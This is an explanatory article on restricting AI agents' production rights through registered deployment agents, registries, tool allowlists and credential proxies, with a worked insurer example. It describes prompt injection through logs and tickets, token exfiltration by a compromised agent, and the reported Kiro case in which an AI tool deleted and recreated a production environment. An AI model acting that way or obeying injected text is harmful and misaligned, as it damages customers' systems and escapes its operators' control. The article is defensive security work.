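# Registered deployment agents: how an AI assistant can request production changes without holding production rights

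## Why a general assistant should not hold production rights

A registered deployment agent is an AI system that a company sets up with its own name and accountable owner. Its one job is to put new versions of software into service, check that they work, and withdraw them if they fail. A general assistant is an AI system that many employees use for many kinds of work. It can ask the deployment agent for a release but cannot carry one out, because the deployment agent, not the assistant, holds production rights, the technical ability to change the live systems that customers use.

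A general assistant should not hold production rights, for reasons that come partly from 1970s computer security and partly from more recent problems, including an Amazon outage whose cause is still disputed. Letting the assistant do whatever the employee using it may do would be simpler, because the company wouldn't need a second system and the employee wouldn't have to wait.

### Agents, tools and credentials

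An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and other software carries it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The model receives a list of tool definitions and produces a structured call to one of them. The host program executes the call and returns the result, which may affect the model's next step. A tool is any operation the agent can call this way, such as a database query, a file edit or a command on a server. Many tools now reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which took actions.

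A credential is the password, key or token a program uses to show another system whose account it is using. The model does not need to see it, since the host program can attach it to the call. The person who wanted something done, the model that picked the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may therefore be four different parties. A valid credential identifies the calling account but does not show whether anyone entitled to request this particular action wanted it. Surapani and colleagues treat that gap as the central security problem of such agents.

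### How a change reaches customers

The production environment is the set of servers, databases and settings that serves real customers. Companies also keep development and staging environments, which are copies for testing changes, where mistakes do little harm. To change the software, a developer submits new code to a shared repository, and a colleague reviews it. A build service then compiles the code and runs tests, and the new version goes to staging and then to production. Engineers call the automated part of this route a pipeline. *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation*, Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, recommends much the same route and warns that manual deployments are error-prone.

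InfoQ's *Clare Liguori on Automating Safe and “Hands-Off” Deployments at AWS*, an interview from some years before the outage with a principal engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes how Amazon deploys changes. A change passes through up to three test environments, each closer to production than the last, then goes to a single machine or a small slice of traffic before it spreads. Code review is the last time a person looks at the change, and the pipeline rejects any change that has skipped it. Liguori said AWS automated the rest because people deploy the wrong package or roll back too slowly.

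On this route, the pipeline holds production rights, so the developer does not need them. Some engineers also have direct access to live systems, because things break in ways that pipelines aren't designed to handle.

### Two security rules and one newer attack

Least privilege is the rule that a program or person should have only the access the task requires. Seamons (2017) traces the wording to a 1974 article on the Multics operating system, in which the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer called for "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". Applying the rule requires knowing what the job is, and nobody can specify that for a general assistant, because its job is whatever the next employee asks for. An access list that covered every plausible request would include a large part of the company's systems. A deployment agent's job can be described in one line, so its access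 can be limited to what that job requires.

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person should be able to complete a sensitive action alone. It comes from bookkeeping, where the clerk who approves a payment should not also issue it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discusses a file that could change only if two users agreed. Its glossary defines a "protected subsystem" as a bundle of programs and data that outsiders can use only by calling it at designated entry points. A deployment agent is a fairly direct descendant of that idea. The glossary also defines a "prescript", a rule that someone must satisfy before gaining access, meant to make room for human judgment about whether the access is necessary. The release manager's approval serves the same purpose in the insurer example below.

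Neither rule was written for a program that might follow instructions in the documents it reads. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an AI model will read, and the model follows them. This works because the user's request and the retrieved material both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from quoted text. USENIX's *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a set of conference slides, describes a scenario close to deployment work. An attacker gets an application to write a malicious command into its own log. When an agent later reads the log to diagnose a problem, it executes the command and leaks keys or customer data.

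Attackers have also targeted the tools themselves. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that a malicious prompt was found in an Amazon coding extension in 2025. AWS attributed this to a token whose scope was too broad.

Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way around authorization, because the agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. On that view, the harm depends heavily on what the agent can do. A general assistant reads emails, tickets, wikis and web pages, and outsiders can write to several of those. If the same assistant holds production rights, any text an outsider writes there is a possible route to the live systems. Removing those rights limits what a fooled assistant can do directly, although it doesn't make the assistant harder to fool.

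### The Kiro outage

Kiro is an Amazon coding tool that can make changes as well as suggest them. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported on an interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, the tool decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the newspaper's account, that AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer operating it and gave it the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required.

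Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the event affected one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. Amazon called the event brief in a statement to Reuters, carried by The Standard, but did not say how long the service was down, so the figure of 13 hours comes from the newspaper's sources. TechTarget pointed out that Amazon's public reply neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

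The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which the Financial Times linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

Access controls can be designed without settling much of this dispute. In both accounts, an AI tool was working under an engineer's role that had more production access than it should have had. Amazon's remark that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem seems right, and it is also a good argument for taking production rights away from tools that do not need them. An agent adds discretion. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote the deletion into it, whereas Kiro, if the newspaper's sources are correct, itself chose deletion as the solution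 to a problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, lists deleting a database among the irreversible acts that call for stricter limits than, say, drafting an email.

By default, Kiro asks for approval before it acts, but it asks the engineer who is already using it. That engineer may be tired or may have turned the prompt off. Separation of duties requires approval from someone else, so Kiro's default protects less than it seems to.

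Amazon's main remedy supports the same conclusion. After the incident, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with staff training. The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The remedy seems odd because the pipelines Liguori described had long rejected unreviewed code. The December change most likely bypassed the pipelines through the direct route that engineers keep for repairs, but Amazon has not published enough detail to confirm this.

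By August 2026 at least one team at Amazon was running an agent on stricter terms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), a post on Kiro's own blog, describes an agent that investigates alarms with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. In one case it posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and an engineer decided what to do. Reads made up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. The post comes from the team that builds the product and does not present the design as a response to the outage. Still, the figure suggests that an agent can do much useful operations work without being able to change anything.

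Withholding production rights from an assistant does not stop a person who holds those rights from acting on its bad advice. In March 2026, reports tied several outages of Amazon's retail site to AI-assisted coding. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that in this one an engineer had followed wrong advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) cited internal documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the trend. Even in the incident Amazon acknowledged, a deployment agent would have prevented the outage only if it, or whoever approved the change, had caught the mistake.

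### One request at an insurer

*CI/CD integration and deployment*, a lesson on using Anthropic's coding agent in a release pipeline, uses the example of an insurance company with an online claims portal. Agent jobs there hold no production credentials by default, and a named release manager must authorize each production release. Anthropic writes that the agent "may act up to the production gate and cannot pass it". The lesson does not divide the work between a general assistant and a separately registered deployment agent. That division extends Anthropic's design, and no company appears to have published an account of the whole arrangement in operation.

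Suppose Ruth Adler, a developer at the insurer, wants version 4f2c9e1 of the claims portal to go live. The version name is the short form of an identifier that the code repository assigns to each saved change. This version has already passed code review, the automated tests and a trial in staging. Adler works through the general assistant, which colleagues in claims handling and finance also use. Joan Petrie of the platform team owns the deployment agent and is responsible for what it can do. Karl Lindqvist is the release manager.

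1. Adler asks the general assistant to put version 4f2c9e1 of the claims portal into production.
2. The assistant collects the test results and the change ticket, which is the company's record of the proposed release, and sends the deployment agent a request. It has the right to request a release and holds no credential that the production systems would accept.
3. The deployment agent checks that the assistant may make such a request for Adler and that the ticket names the same version. The ticket carries no approval yet, so the release gate, a check outside the control of either agent, blocks the release.
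4. Lindqvist reads the ticket and the test results and approves version 4f2c9e1.
5. The deployment agent releases that version with its own credential.
6. It watches the portal's error rate for several minutes. If too many requests fail, it restores the previous version, which it may do without a new approval.
7. It reports the outcome to the assistant, which passes it on to Adler. The ticket and the logs now show who asked, who approved and which agent acted.

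Petrie registers the agent and decides which tools it has before the sequence begins. She takes no part in the sequence itself, but she has work to do afterward if the agent does something it should not have been able to do.

If the assistant had concluded at step 2, as Kiro reportedly did, that it would be best to delete the environment and build a new one, it could only have asked the deployment agent, which has no tool for deleting environments. But if 4f2c9e1 contains a fault that the tests missed and Lindqvist overlooks, the deployment agent will still release it to customers, and the error check at step 6 is the remaining chance to catch it. The deployment agent also now holds the production rights, so an attacker who cannot change the portal directly through the assistant may try to use the assistant to mislead the deployment agent. Security researchers call this the confused deputy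 problem.

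## What the registry record contains and who answers for the agent

Joan Petrie has to register the deployment agent before Ruth Adler can get anything released through it. An agent registry is a database of an organization's AI agents. Each agent has a registry record, which states what the agent is for, who answers for it and what it may do. Many companies want a registry because they have lost count of their agents. InfoQ (2026), reporting on AWS's product, described platform teams that do not know which agents exist, who owns them or whether anyone approved them.

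The registry record for an agent with production rights must include enough information for a reviewer to judge whether the agent should run at all. It must also list someone who can switch the agent off, so that an engineer dealing with a bad release at night knows whom to contact.

### The fields of a record

The identity field ties the record to the account the agent uses to log in to other systems, rather than to a display name, because anyone might give a second agent a similar name. The account should belong to this agent alone. If the deployment agent shared an account with a backup script, the insurer could not tell from the production logs which of them had restarted a server.

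The agent's recorded purpose should be narrow enough for a reviewer to use it to refuse a tool. "Supports the claims platform" would justify almost any tool, but if the purpose is "releases, checks and rolls back the claims portal", a reviewer can refuse one that reads customers' claims.

The owner field names whoever answers for the agent, and the tool list covers every operation the agent can call. The permitted callers field lists the people and agents that may send it requests, and the general assistant's right to request belongs there. The approval policy sets out which actions need consent, who must give it and on what evidence.

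The version field refers to the agent, not the software it releases. It should identify the agent's model, written instructions and tool list together, because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. The status field shows whether the agent is a draft, approved or retired.

A complete record for the insurer's agent might look like this. The right-hand column shows what must act on each entry for it to have any effect.

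| Field | Entry | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Claims portal deployment agent; account "deploy-claims", which no other program uses | The login system |
| Purpose | Release approved versions of the claims portal, check them and roll them back | Reviewers only |
| Owner | Joan Petrie, platform team, with a named deputy; the head of the claims portal answers for the purpose | The login system, if it gives these people powers over the account |
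| Tools | Read a change ticket; read test results; release a version; read the error rate; restore the previous version | The server that runs the tools |
| Permitted callers | The general assistant, on behalf of the portal's developers | The service that receives requests |
| Approval policy | The release manager approves each release by its exact version; restoring the previous version needs no approval | The release gate |
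| Version | 1.4: model release of September 2026, instructions 12, tool list 5 | A check when the agent starts |
| Status | Approved by the security team on November 9, 2026; next review on February 9, 2027, or at any change | A check when the agent starts |

This is a constructed example, and a company would have to assemble parts of it. The registry fields that AWS and HashiCorp publish include no built-in field for permitted callers or the approval policy. AWS customers can add their own fields, but AWS limits each text value to 128 characters, so an approval policy field would have to reference a document kept elsewhere.

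### From draft to approved

AWS offered its Agent Registry as a preview from spring 2026 and made it generally available on August 31 (AWS, 2026). Instructions from the preview period can be outdated. According to AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide*, the service moved to new command names and a new record format on August 6, with October 30 as the closing date for the old ones.

A record starts as a draft. Its publisher, usually the developer who built the agent, fills it in and submits it, which changes its status to pending approval. A curator then approves or rejects it, and can later mark it deprecated (retired). People and programs searching the registry find only approved records, according to AWS's *RegistryRecordSummary*. Curators must also give a written reason for each decision, as AWS's *SDK for PHP V3* documents, so a later investigator can see why a curator approved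 the agent.

By default, a curator has to decide on every submission, but a company can switch on a rule that approves everything. The rule applies to a whole registry, so an insurer that wants quick approval for harmless tools should keep its deployment agent in a separate registry.

AWS has one permission for submitting a record and another for changing its status. The insurer can therefore apply separation of duties to the registration itself by letting Petrie submit the record and only the security team approve it. AWS does not require this separation. According to its *Concepts and terminology*, the curator is often also the registry's administrator, who can both create and approve records. The sample access policy in AWS's migration guide grants both permissions to the same holder, so if the insurer copied it, Petrie could approve her own agent. During the preview, a tester at Classmethod,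 a Japanese cloud company, noticed that the approve button simply appeared in the console and worried that anyone could press it.

When a publisher edits a pending or approved record, the record returns to draft and must be approved again, according to AWS's launch post. *Agent Discovery at Runtime With AWS Agent Registry*, by Caylent, a consultancy that worked with the product before its release, notes that searches still return the approved version until a curator accepts the new one. If Petrie changes the running agent and edits its record on the same day, the general assistant may work from an outdated description for a week.

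### Who answers for the agent

In AWS's registry, a record can pass through all these states with no responsible person listed. The properties AWS lists include the cloud account that created the record, which may serve a whole department, but not an owner. A company can add an owner field as custom metadata, and should do so for any agent with production rights.

Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys and issuing them to other programs, has an owner field in its agent records, but HashiCorp's *Agent registry* marks it as optional. Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing agents' login identities, is the only one of the three that requires whoever creates an agent identity to name a responsible person or group.

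Microsoft Entra divides responsibility for an agent between owners and sponsors. Owners handle technical administration, such as managing the agent's credentials and changing its settings. Sponsors are accountable for its purpose. They decide whether the company still needs the agent, justify the access it requests and may have to judge whether its behavior was expected during a security incident. Each agent identity must have at least one sponsor, but owners are optional. Certain kinds of group can be sponsors, while owners must be individual people or programs.

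Separating the owner from the sponsor makes sense because the engineer who understands an agent's credentials often doesn't know whether the business still needs the agent. At the insurer, Petrie would be the owner and the head of the claims portal would be the sponsor. If the agent started releasing software at three in the morning, the sponsor could disable it without waiting for Petrie and would not need access to its credentials. Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent on whether the sponsor could switch it back on. One passage reserves re-enabling for owners, while another lists enabling among a sponsor's powers. The insurer should test this before an incident.

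Requiring a sponsor ensures that someone is named, but not that this person gives the agent any attention. When someone creates an agent through an application without specifying a sponsor, Entra normally makes that person the sponsor. A developer who leaves the field empty can therefore become accountable for the business purpose of a production agent.

### Catalog or enforcement

The registry record limits what the deployment agent can do only if a program checks the agent's calls against the record and blocks any that it doesn't cover. If the registry is only a catalog, somebody could give the running agent a sixth tool, one that deletes environments, and the tool would work even though the record doesn't list it.

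AWS's *agent-registry-control* describes AWS Agent Registry as a "managed catalog". The registry's access controls determine who may search it, but not who may call the agents listed there. Caylent points out that a company must control that separately. A developer who finds an agent receives its address, then has to apply for credentials through another process.

For now, if a curator at the insurer rejected the deployment agent's record, searchers would no longer find the agent, but its production rights would stay the same. This may change. AWS plans to apply the registry's decisions when someone calls an agent. Check Point, a security company, is connecting its monitoring to the registry so that it can compare an agent's actions with those declared in its record and block the agent if necessary.

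Entra enforces control at the level of identity. An agent's owners and sponsors have powers over its account, including the power to disable it, but naming them does not restrict individual tools. Microsoft's guidance on these roles also doesn't specify how quickly a disabled agent loses access it has already obtained, which could matter if a deployment agent is halfway through a release.

Vault enforces part of its record. Each record belongs to exactly one Vault identity, and no identity can have two records, so two teams cannot register the same login under different rules. The record also includes an authorization ceiling, and Vault refuses any request the agent makes on someone else's behalf that exceeds it. Vault does not enforce the description or the owner, which are there for human readers. The record has no field for tools, agent version or status.

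Vault also exempts unregistered agents from its rules for agents, because HashiCorp classes any identity without an agent record as an ordinary program. If a team forgets to register its agent, the team gets no error message and the ceiling does not apply to the agent.

Automatic detection can help find some forgotten agents. AWS's registry can now search all of a company's AWS accounts for agents and enter them as drafts for review. It detects only agents that run on or connect through AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, although AWS intends to cover its other services later. It would miss the insurer's deployment agent if that agent ran on an ordinary build server.

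### Questions for the reviewer

A curator who opens Petrie's draft sees Petrie's own description of her agent. AWS acknowledges that approvers have only the information publishers supply, and that companies have to build their own assessments. It recommends at least a search for duplicates, a security scan and a human signature. At the insurer, the reviewer should also compare the record with evidence that Petrie did not write for the submission, especially the running agent's tool settings and its account permissions.

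The reviewer still needs to know what to look for. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, published the four questions that the security team at Anthropic asks about a proposed agent. Jason Clinton is the company's deputy chief information security officer. Slightly shortened, the questions are:

1. What untrusted content does the agent take in? Clinton counts anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter.
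2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. How much damage could it do if it went wrong?
4. How well can the company see what it does, and tell its actions from those of people?

Clinton answers them for an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to incidents. It can read production logs, run a Slack channel and draft a report afterward. Clinton says the agent takes in no untrusted content, because the logs and messages are internal, and can write only messages and new documents. Clinton also says that at worst it would post mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel, and that the security team's monitoring system receives every action.

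The answer about untrusted content looks generous, since the attack in the USENIX slides arrives through an application's own internal log.

The insurer's agent can receive an attacker's words in a request from the general assistant, even though the assistant is internal. Change tickets and error messages from a public website can also contain such text. Petrie can reduce the exposure by having the agent accept only an application name, a version identifier and a ticket number, and by giving it the portal's error rate as a number instead of log text. The ticket itself still contains some free text, so the record should list ticket text as untrusted content.

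The agent can release an approved version of the portal and restore the previous one. It does both under its own account and logs the name of the person who asked, in this case Adler. Clinton distinguishes single-purpose agents with their own accounts from assistants that work under an employee's login. Accountability is unclear between the two, where an agent uses someone's identity in systems that person is not watching. The deployment agent avoids this ambiguity as long as it releases software with its own credentials.

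The damage the agent could do depends on the release gate. If the gate works, the agent cannot put arbitrary code on the portal. It could still release an approved version at a bad moment and leave customers unable to file claims until engineers repaired the portal by hand.

The rollback deserves more suspicion because it needs no approval. If version 4f2c9e1 closes a security hole, restoring its predecessor reopens the hole, and an attacker who can drive up the error rate might trigger the rollback from outside. A reviewer could accept this risk if the agent can go back only one version and every rollback alerts Karl Lindqvist, the release manager.

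To demonstrate visibility, Petrie should run a trial release in staging and show the reviewer the resulting log entries, because a statement in the record that logs exist is weak evidence. The entries should distinguish the deployment agent's account from the assistant's and from Adler's.

Given these answers, a curator could reasonably approve the agent for the claims portal alone and wait for a few weeks of logs before letting it release anything else. Anthropic similarly defaults to switching an agent on for a small group, watching what happens and then widening access.

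### Changes to the agent

The curator approved one combination of model, instructions and tools. AWS protects that decision by returning the record to draft, but only when somebody edits it. Somebody will probably edit the record when the agent gets a new tool, since the record describes the agent's abilities, but may not when the model changes, because the record has no built-in field for it. Yet according to Clinton, Anthropic's incident-response agent did something it had never done before after a model upgrade, even though its tools and permissions hadn't changed. The insurer should therefore review the agent again when its model changes.

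The insurer could enforce the approved record with a check at startup. The program that launches the deployment agent would compare the agent's model, instructions and tool list with the record and stop if they differed. AWS's registry supplies the record but does not make the comparison, so the insurer would have to write the check.

In one of the routes Caylent describes, the release pipeline updates the record after deploying the new version of an agent. Caylent warns that the deployment can succeed while the record update fails or waits for approval. This leaves searchers with stale information for a while if the agent summarizes documents, but if it holds production rights, an unreviewed version is already working on live systems. The insurer should have its curator approve the new version before starting it. Petrie should still be able to remove a tool without waiting for anyone.

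In AWS's process, any update returns a record to draft, so correcting a typo requires the same approval as adding a tool that can delete a database. A curator who sees mostly typo corrections will get used to approving updates without reading them. A short comparison of the old and new records, with changes to the model, tools, callers or approval policy listed first, would help more than adding another approver.

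### Departures and retirement

An agent's account stays open when its owner leaves. If Petrie resigns, the insurer closes her login, but the deployment agent keeps releasing software with its own. An agent that still works but has nobody to answer for it is an orphan.

Microsoft advises companies to plan for succession when a sponsor moves or leaves, and a group of sponsors can outlast any one member. But everyone in a group can assume someone else is paying attention. At registration, Vault checks that an agent's identity exists, but HashiCorp documents no such check on the owner, so a departed employee's name could stay in the record for years.

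The insurer can handle departures mostly through its personnel process. When an employee gives notice, somebody searches the registry for that person's name and assigns each agent to a successor before the employee's last day. If nobody accepts the deployment agent, the insurer should suspend it. Developers would then have to release the portal through the ordinary pipeline, and the inconvenience would give a manager a reason to appoint a successor.

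The regular review scheduled in the record catches what the personnel process misses, but it should not be the main safeguard. Clinton similarly argues that quarterly reviews of a risk register cannot keep up with systems that change more often than once a quarter.

When an agent is retired, its access should be removed before its record. In AWS's registry, deprecating the record hides it from searchers, but the agent and its account keep working. In Vault, deleting the record while leaving the identity in place could make matters worse, because the agent would become an ordinary program with no ceiling. Entra acts on the identity directly. A sponsor can disable the identity or delete it reversibly, and an owner can restore a deleted identity or delete it permanently.

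At the insurer, Petrie would withdraw the account's production rights, confirm that a test release fails, remove the assistant's right to request and then ask the curator to deprecate the record. AWS's registry sends a notification whenever a record is deprecated. The insurer could use this notification to withdraw access automatically, in case a curator deprecates the record and forgets the other steps. The insurer should keep the deprecated record instead of deleting it, because a fault in the claims portal may be discovered months after the agent that released it has been retired.

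## The deployment agent's tools and credentials

The registry record for Joan Petrie's deployment agent lists five tools. Three deal with the live claims portal. One releases a version, another reads the error rate and the third restores the previous version.

Anthropic has published a worked example of these three tools. The company's guide to developing software with AI agents, *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, recommends making an agent's deployment powers "an allowlist rather than a shell script with credentials". A shell runs any command it is given, so an agent with a shell and a production key could do anything the key's account is allowed to do, including deleting the environment. Without a shell, the agent can take only the three actions its tools provide.

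### The three tools

In Anthropic's example, the tools have very small inputs.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| release | A version and, in production, a change ticket | A release ID, once the rollout finishes |
| status | Nothing | Each endpoint's rate of server errors in the five minutes after the last release |
| rollback | Nothing | The version that is live again |

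An endpoint is one address within the portal, such as the one that receives new claims. A server error is a response indicating that the portal failed, not that the customer asked for something that doesn't exist.

Much of the restriction on the agent comes from the inputs its tools accept. Because release takes a version identifier instead of a file or a command, the agent cannot send code to the portal unless someone has saved it to the repository. The status tool itself waits the full five minutes, so the agent cannot declare a release healthy after ten seconds. Since rollback takes no input, a misled agent cannot pick an old version with a known security hole.

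Anthropic does not specify what a second call to rollback would do. If each call went back one more version, an agent that kept calling the tool could still return to the version with the old hole. The insurer should make the tool reject a second call until another release has gone out.

Clinton likewise recommends removing any operation a company especially fears, such as deleting the production database, from the agent's tools. Clinton also warns that an agent with a browser or a command line could still delete the database that way. A short tool list therefore limits an agent only if none of the tools is general-purpose.

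### One server for each environment

The agent reaches its tools through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents over the common interface. Anthropic's example has three servers, one each for development, staging and production, and each offers the same three tools. A single server with an extra "environment" argument would be easier to maintain.

There are three servers because of how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles permissions. A rule that allows an MCP tool can specify the server and the tool but not the tool's arguments. With a single server, a rule that let the agent release to staging would also let it release to production.

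A company could try to close that gap with a rule that forbids the argument "production". Anthropic supports such a rule for MCP tools, but only if someone passes it on the command line when starting the agent. The rule also matches only exact text, and it never matches an argument that the model leaves out. If the model wrote "prod", or omitted the argument on a server that defaults to production, the release would go through. With separate servers, the company can list what it permits and leave everything else off.

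Claude Code enforces these rules itself, so text that the model reads cannot change them. But the rules depend on the servers' names, and Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates* points out that whoever adds a server chooses its name. Someone could add a server called "deploy-dev" that points at production. Anthropic therefore advises having the production server check the change ticket too. This check also helps if a token is stolen, because a thief who uses it to call the server directly bypasses Claude Code and every rule inside it.

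### The staging job

Anthropic's example includes a complete job for releasing to staging:

1. An approved change reaches the main branch of the repository, and the pipeline starts the job.
2. The pipeline puts two secrets into the job's environment: a key for using the AI model and the token for the staging server.
3. Claude Code starts with nobody at the keyboard. The job pre-approves the staging server's three tools and selects a mode called dontAsk, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends for locked-down pipelines. In this mode Claude Code refuses any call that would otherwise have prompted a person, so the job never hangs waiting for an answer.
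4. The agent calls release with the version that the pipeline wrote into its instructions.
5. It calls status and receives the error rates five minutes after the release.
6. If more than 1% of requests to any endpoint ended in a server error, it calls rollback.
7. It writes three lines for the release notes: what it released, what status reported and whether it rolled back.

Two separate controls keep this job away from production. The allowlist covers only the staging tools, and the job has no token that the production server would accept. If somebody added a production tool to the allowlist by mistake, the production server would still refuse the call.

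The 1% rule is weaker because it exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. Nothing stops the model from misreading a figure or skipping the rollback. On a quiet staging server, the rule can also trigger a rollback after a single failure. If an endpoint receives 40 requests in five minutes, one failure is an error rate of 2.5%. The rule also misses any fault that doesn't produce an error, such as a portal showing every customer the wrong payout. For production, the insurer should have an ordinary program compare the error rates with the limit.

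The token is also a problem, because the lesson recommends short-lived tokens for agent jobs but its own example takes the staging token from the pipeline's stored secrets, where companies usually keep long-lived ones. The agent also has more than its three tools. In every mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only shell commands without asking for permission, including commands that print files and text. An agent following hidden instructions might be able to print the token into the release notes. The risk in this job is small, because the agent reads little besides its own tools' results and the token only gives access to staging. An insurer that copied the job for production should remove the shell with a rule that denies the whole tool.

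### Why rollback can have approval in advance

In production, Anthropic takes release off the allowlist, so a release call succeeds only with the release manager's recorded approval. It leaves rollback on the list and describes it as a pre-approved runbook, which is a written procedure for operating a system.

Karl Lindqvist can approve rollback once, months ahead, because its result is predictable. It restores a version that Lindqvist has already approved and customers have already used. Version 4f2c9e1 did not exist when the insurer wrote its approval policy, so nobody could have judged it then. Delaying a rollback for approval also does more harm than delaying a release, because it leaves customers with a broken portal instead of a working one.

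Advance approval makes sense only if the rollback works. The playbook calls for the rollback to be a single command, rehearsed regularly in staging and more often than any other path in the pipeline. For live systems, it specifies a script with no AI model in it that monitors a measure such as the server error rate. If the rate moves three standard deviations from its usual level and there was a recent release, the agent starts the rollback. Requiring a recent release helps against an attacker who drives up the error rate, because that alone would not trigger a rollback.

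This reasoning doesn't apply to some releases. If 4f2c9e1 changes how the portal's database stores claims, the previous version may be unable to read claims filed since the release, and rolling back could do more damage than the original fault. The ticket should state whether a rollback is safe. If it isn't, the insurer should withdraw the advance approval until the next release.

### Where the credential lives

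The deployment agent has to prove to the production server that it may call these tools. The insurer can give it a standing key or a short-lived token, or route its requests through a proxy that adds the credential after they leave the agent.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how an agent running in a pipeline can leak a standing key, which works until somebody changes it. On GitHub, which hosts code repositories and runs their pipelines, everything in a job shares one machine by default, and any process there can read the secrets in environment variables and configuration files. An agent that has shell access and has fallen for a prompt injection can search those places, as well as login keys and logs. It can then upload what it finds or hide it in a public comment. An attacker who gets the key can use it from another computer long after the job has ended.

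A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes how a pipeline job gets one. The company first tells its cloud provider which jobs to trust. When a job runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token that names the repository, the branch and the environment. The job sends this token to the cloud provider, which checks it against the company's conditions for trusting a job and returns an access token that works only until the job ends. The pipeline no longer stores a cloud key that someone could steal.

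During the job, however, a compromised agent can do whatever the access token allows, and a single call is enough to make a bad release. The conditions should name the production environment as well as the repository. If they named only the repository, any job in it could get a production token, including one written by the general assistant.

With a proxy, the agent never has the credential. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the chat service Slack, runs each conversation thread in its own sandbox, an isolated temporary computer, and keeps the company's credentials in a separate store. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes how the system handles a request. The request leaves the sandbox without a credential and reaches the proxy, which checks its destination against rules that an administrator has set. If the destination matches a credential's rule, the proxy fetches that credential,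 attaches it and forwards the request. If the destination is permitted but matches no credential's rule, the proxy forwards the request without one. It blocks all other requests.

When a proxy holds the credential, an attacker who compromises the agent cannot steal it but can still use it for as long as the agent runs. People who talk to the agent can also use the credential without holding it. Anthropic's *Security and data* warns that every member of the channels where the credential applies can read or change whatever the connected account can.

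| Arrangement | What a compromised agent can do during the job | What a thief has afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Standing key in the agent's environment | Use the key, or copy it elsewhere | A working key, until someone replaces it |
| Short-lived token for one job | Use the token, or copy it elsewhere | Nothing, once the token expires |
| Proxy that adds the credential | Use the credential on the permitted addresses | Nothing |

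Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* explains how an administrator can use the proxy's rules to restrict a credential to certain addresses, to certain paths within an address, or to read-only requests. The deployment example needs path restrictions because all three servers share the address deploy.example.com and differ only in their paths. A rule that named only the address would attach a staging credential to requests for production, and the only remaining protection would be the production server's refusal to accept it. The production server also has to distinguish releases from rollbacks, because MCP sends calls to both tools to the same path in the same form and the proxy's rules can't tell them apart.

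A company can also combine a proxy with short-lived tokens. Anthropic's *Connect a gateway* describes a gateway that the company runs between Claude Tag and its internal systems. Anthropic's proxy attaches a signed token that names the agent and expires after 10 minutes. The company's gateway checks the token, decides what that agent may do and replaces the token with the real credential, so Anthropic never stores a long-lived key to the company's systems. The gateway must check which organization the token belongs to, because tokens for all of Anthropic's customers come from the same issuer. Anthropic tests this before connecting a gateway by sending it a token that is valid except for the organization. The gateway must reject that token.

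Clinton's rule at Anthropic is that an agent's environment should never hold "a credential worth stealing". A production token is worth stealing even if it lasts only for one job, so the insurer should put its deployment agent behind a proxy or gateway and use short-lived tokens there. Petrie would have one more service to maintain, and if that service failed, the agent couldn't release or roll back, so an engineer would need another way to restore the portal.

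An agent can still do harm without a credential. GitHub notes that an agent with no secrets could flood a repository with pointless issues and proposed changes. In GitHub's agentic workflows, the agent can only prepare its changes. After it exits, fixed checks filter them, and the company can set a limit, such as three proposed code changes per run. A separate job with its own permissions then applies the changes that pass. The insurer could similarly cap how many releases its agent may make per hour.

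### Restricting the agent's network

An attacker who has tricked an agent into reading a secret still has to get the secret out. Clinton therefore calls a list of permitted destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, provided that all traffic passes through a proxy the agent cannot reconfigure. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a strict version, in which the agent's container has no network connection, only a channel to a proxy outside the container. The insurer's deployment agent would need to reach the deployment server, the ticket system, the test results and the AI model.

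Every permitted destination can also receive stolen data. If the list included a site with public comments, the agent could post a secret there. Some proxies are also easy to bypass, because they check only the destination name that the agent's software gives them and cannot see inside the encrypted request. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach other hosts this way, and that preventing it requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

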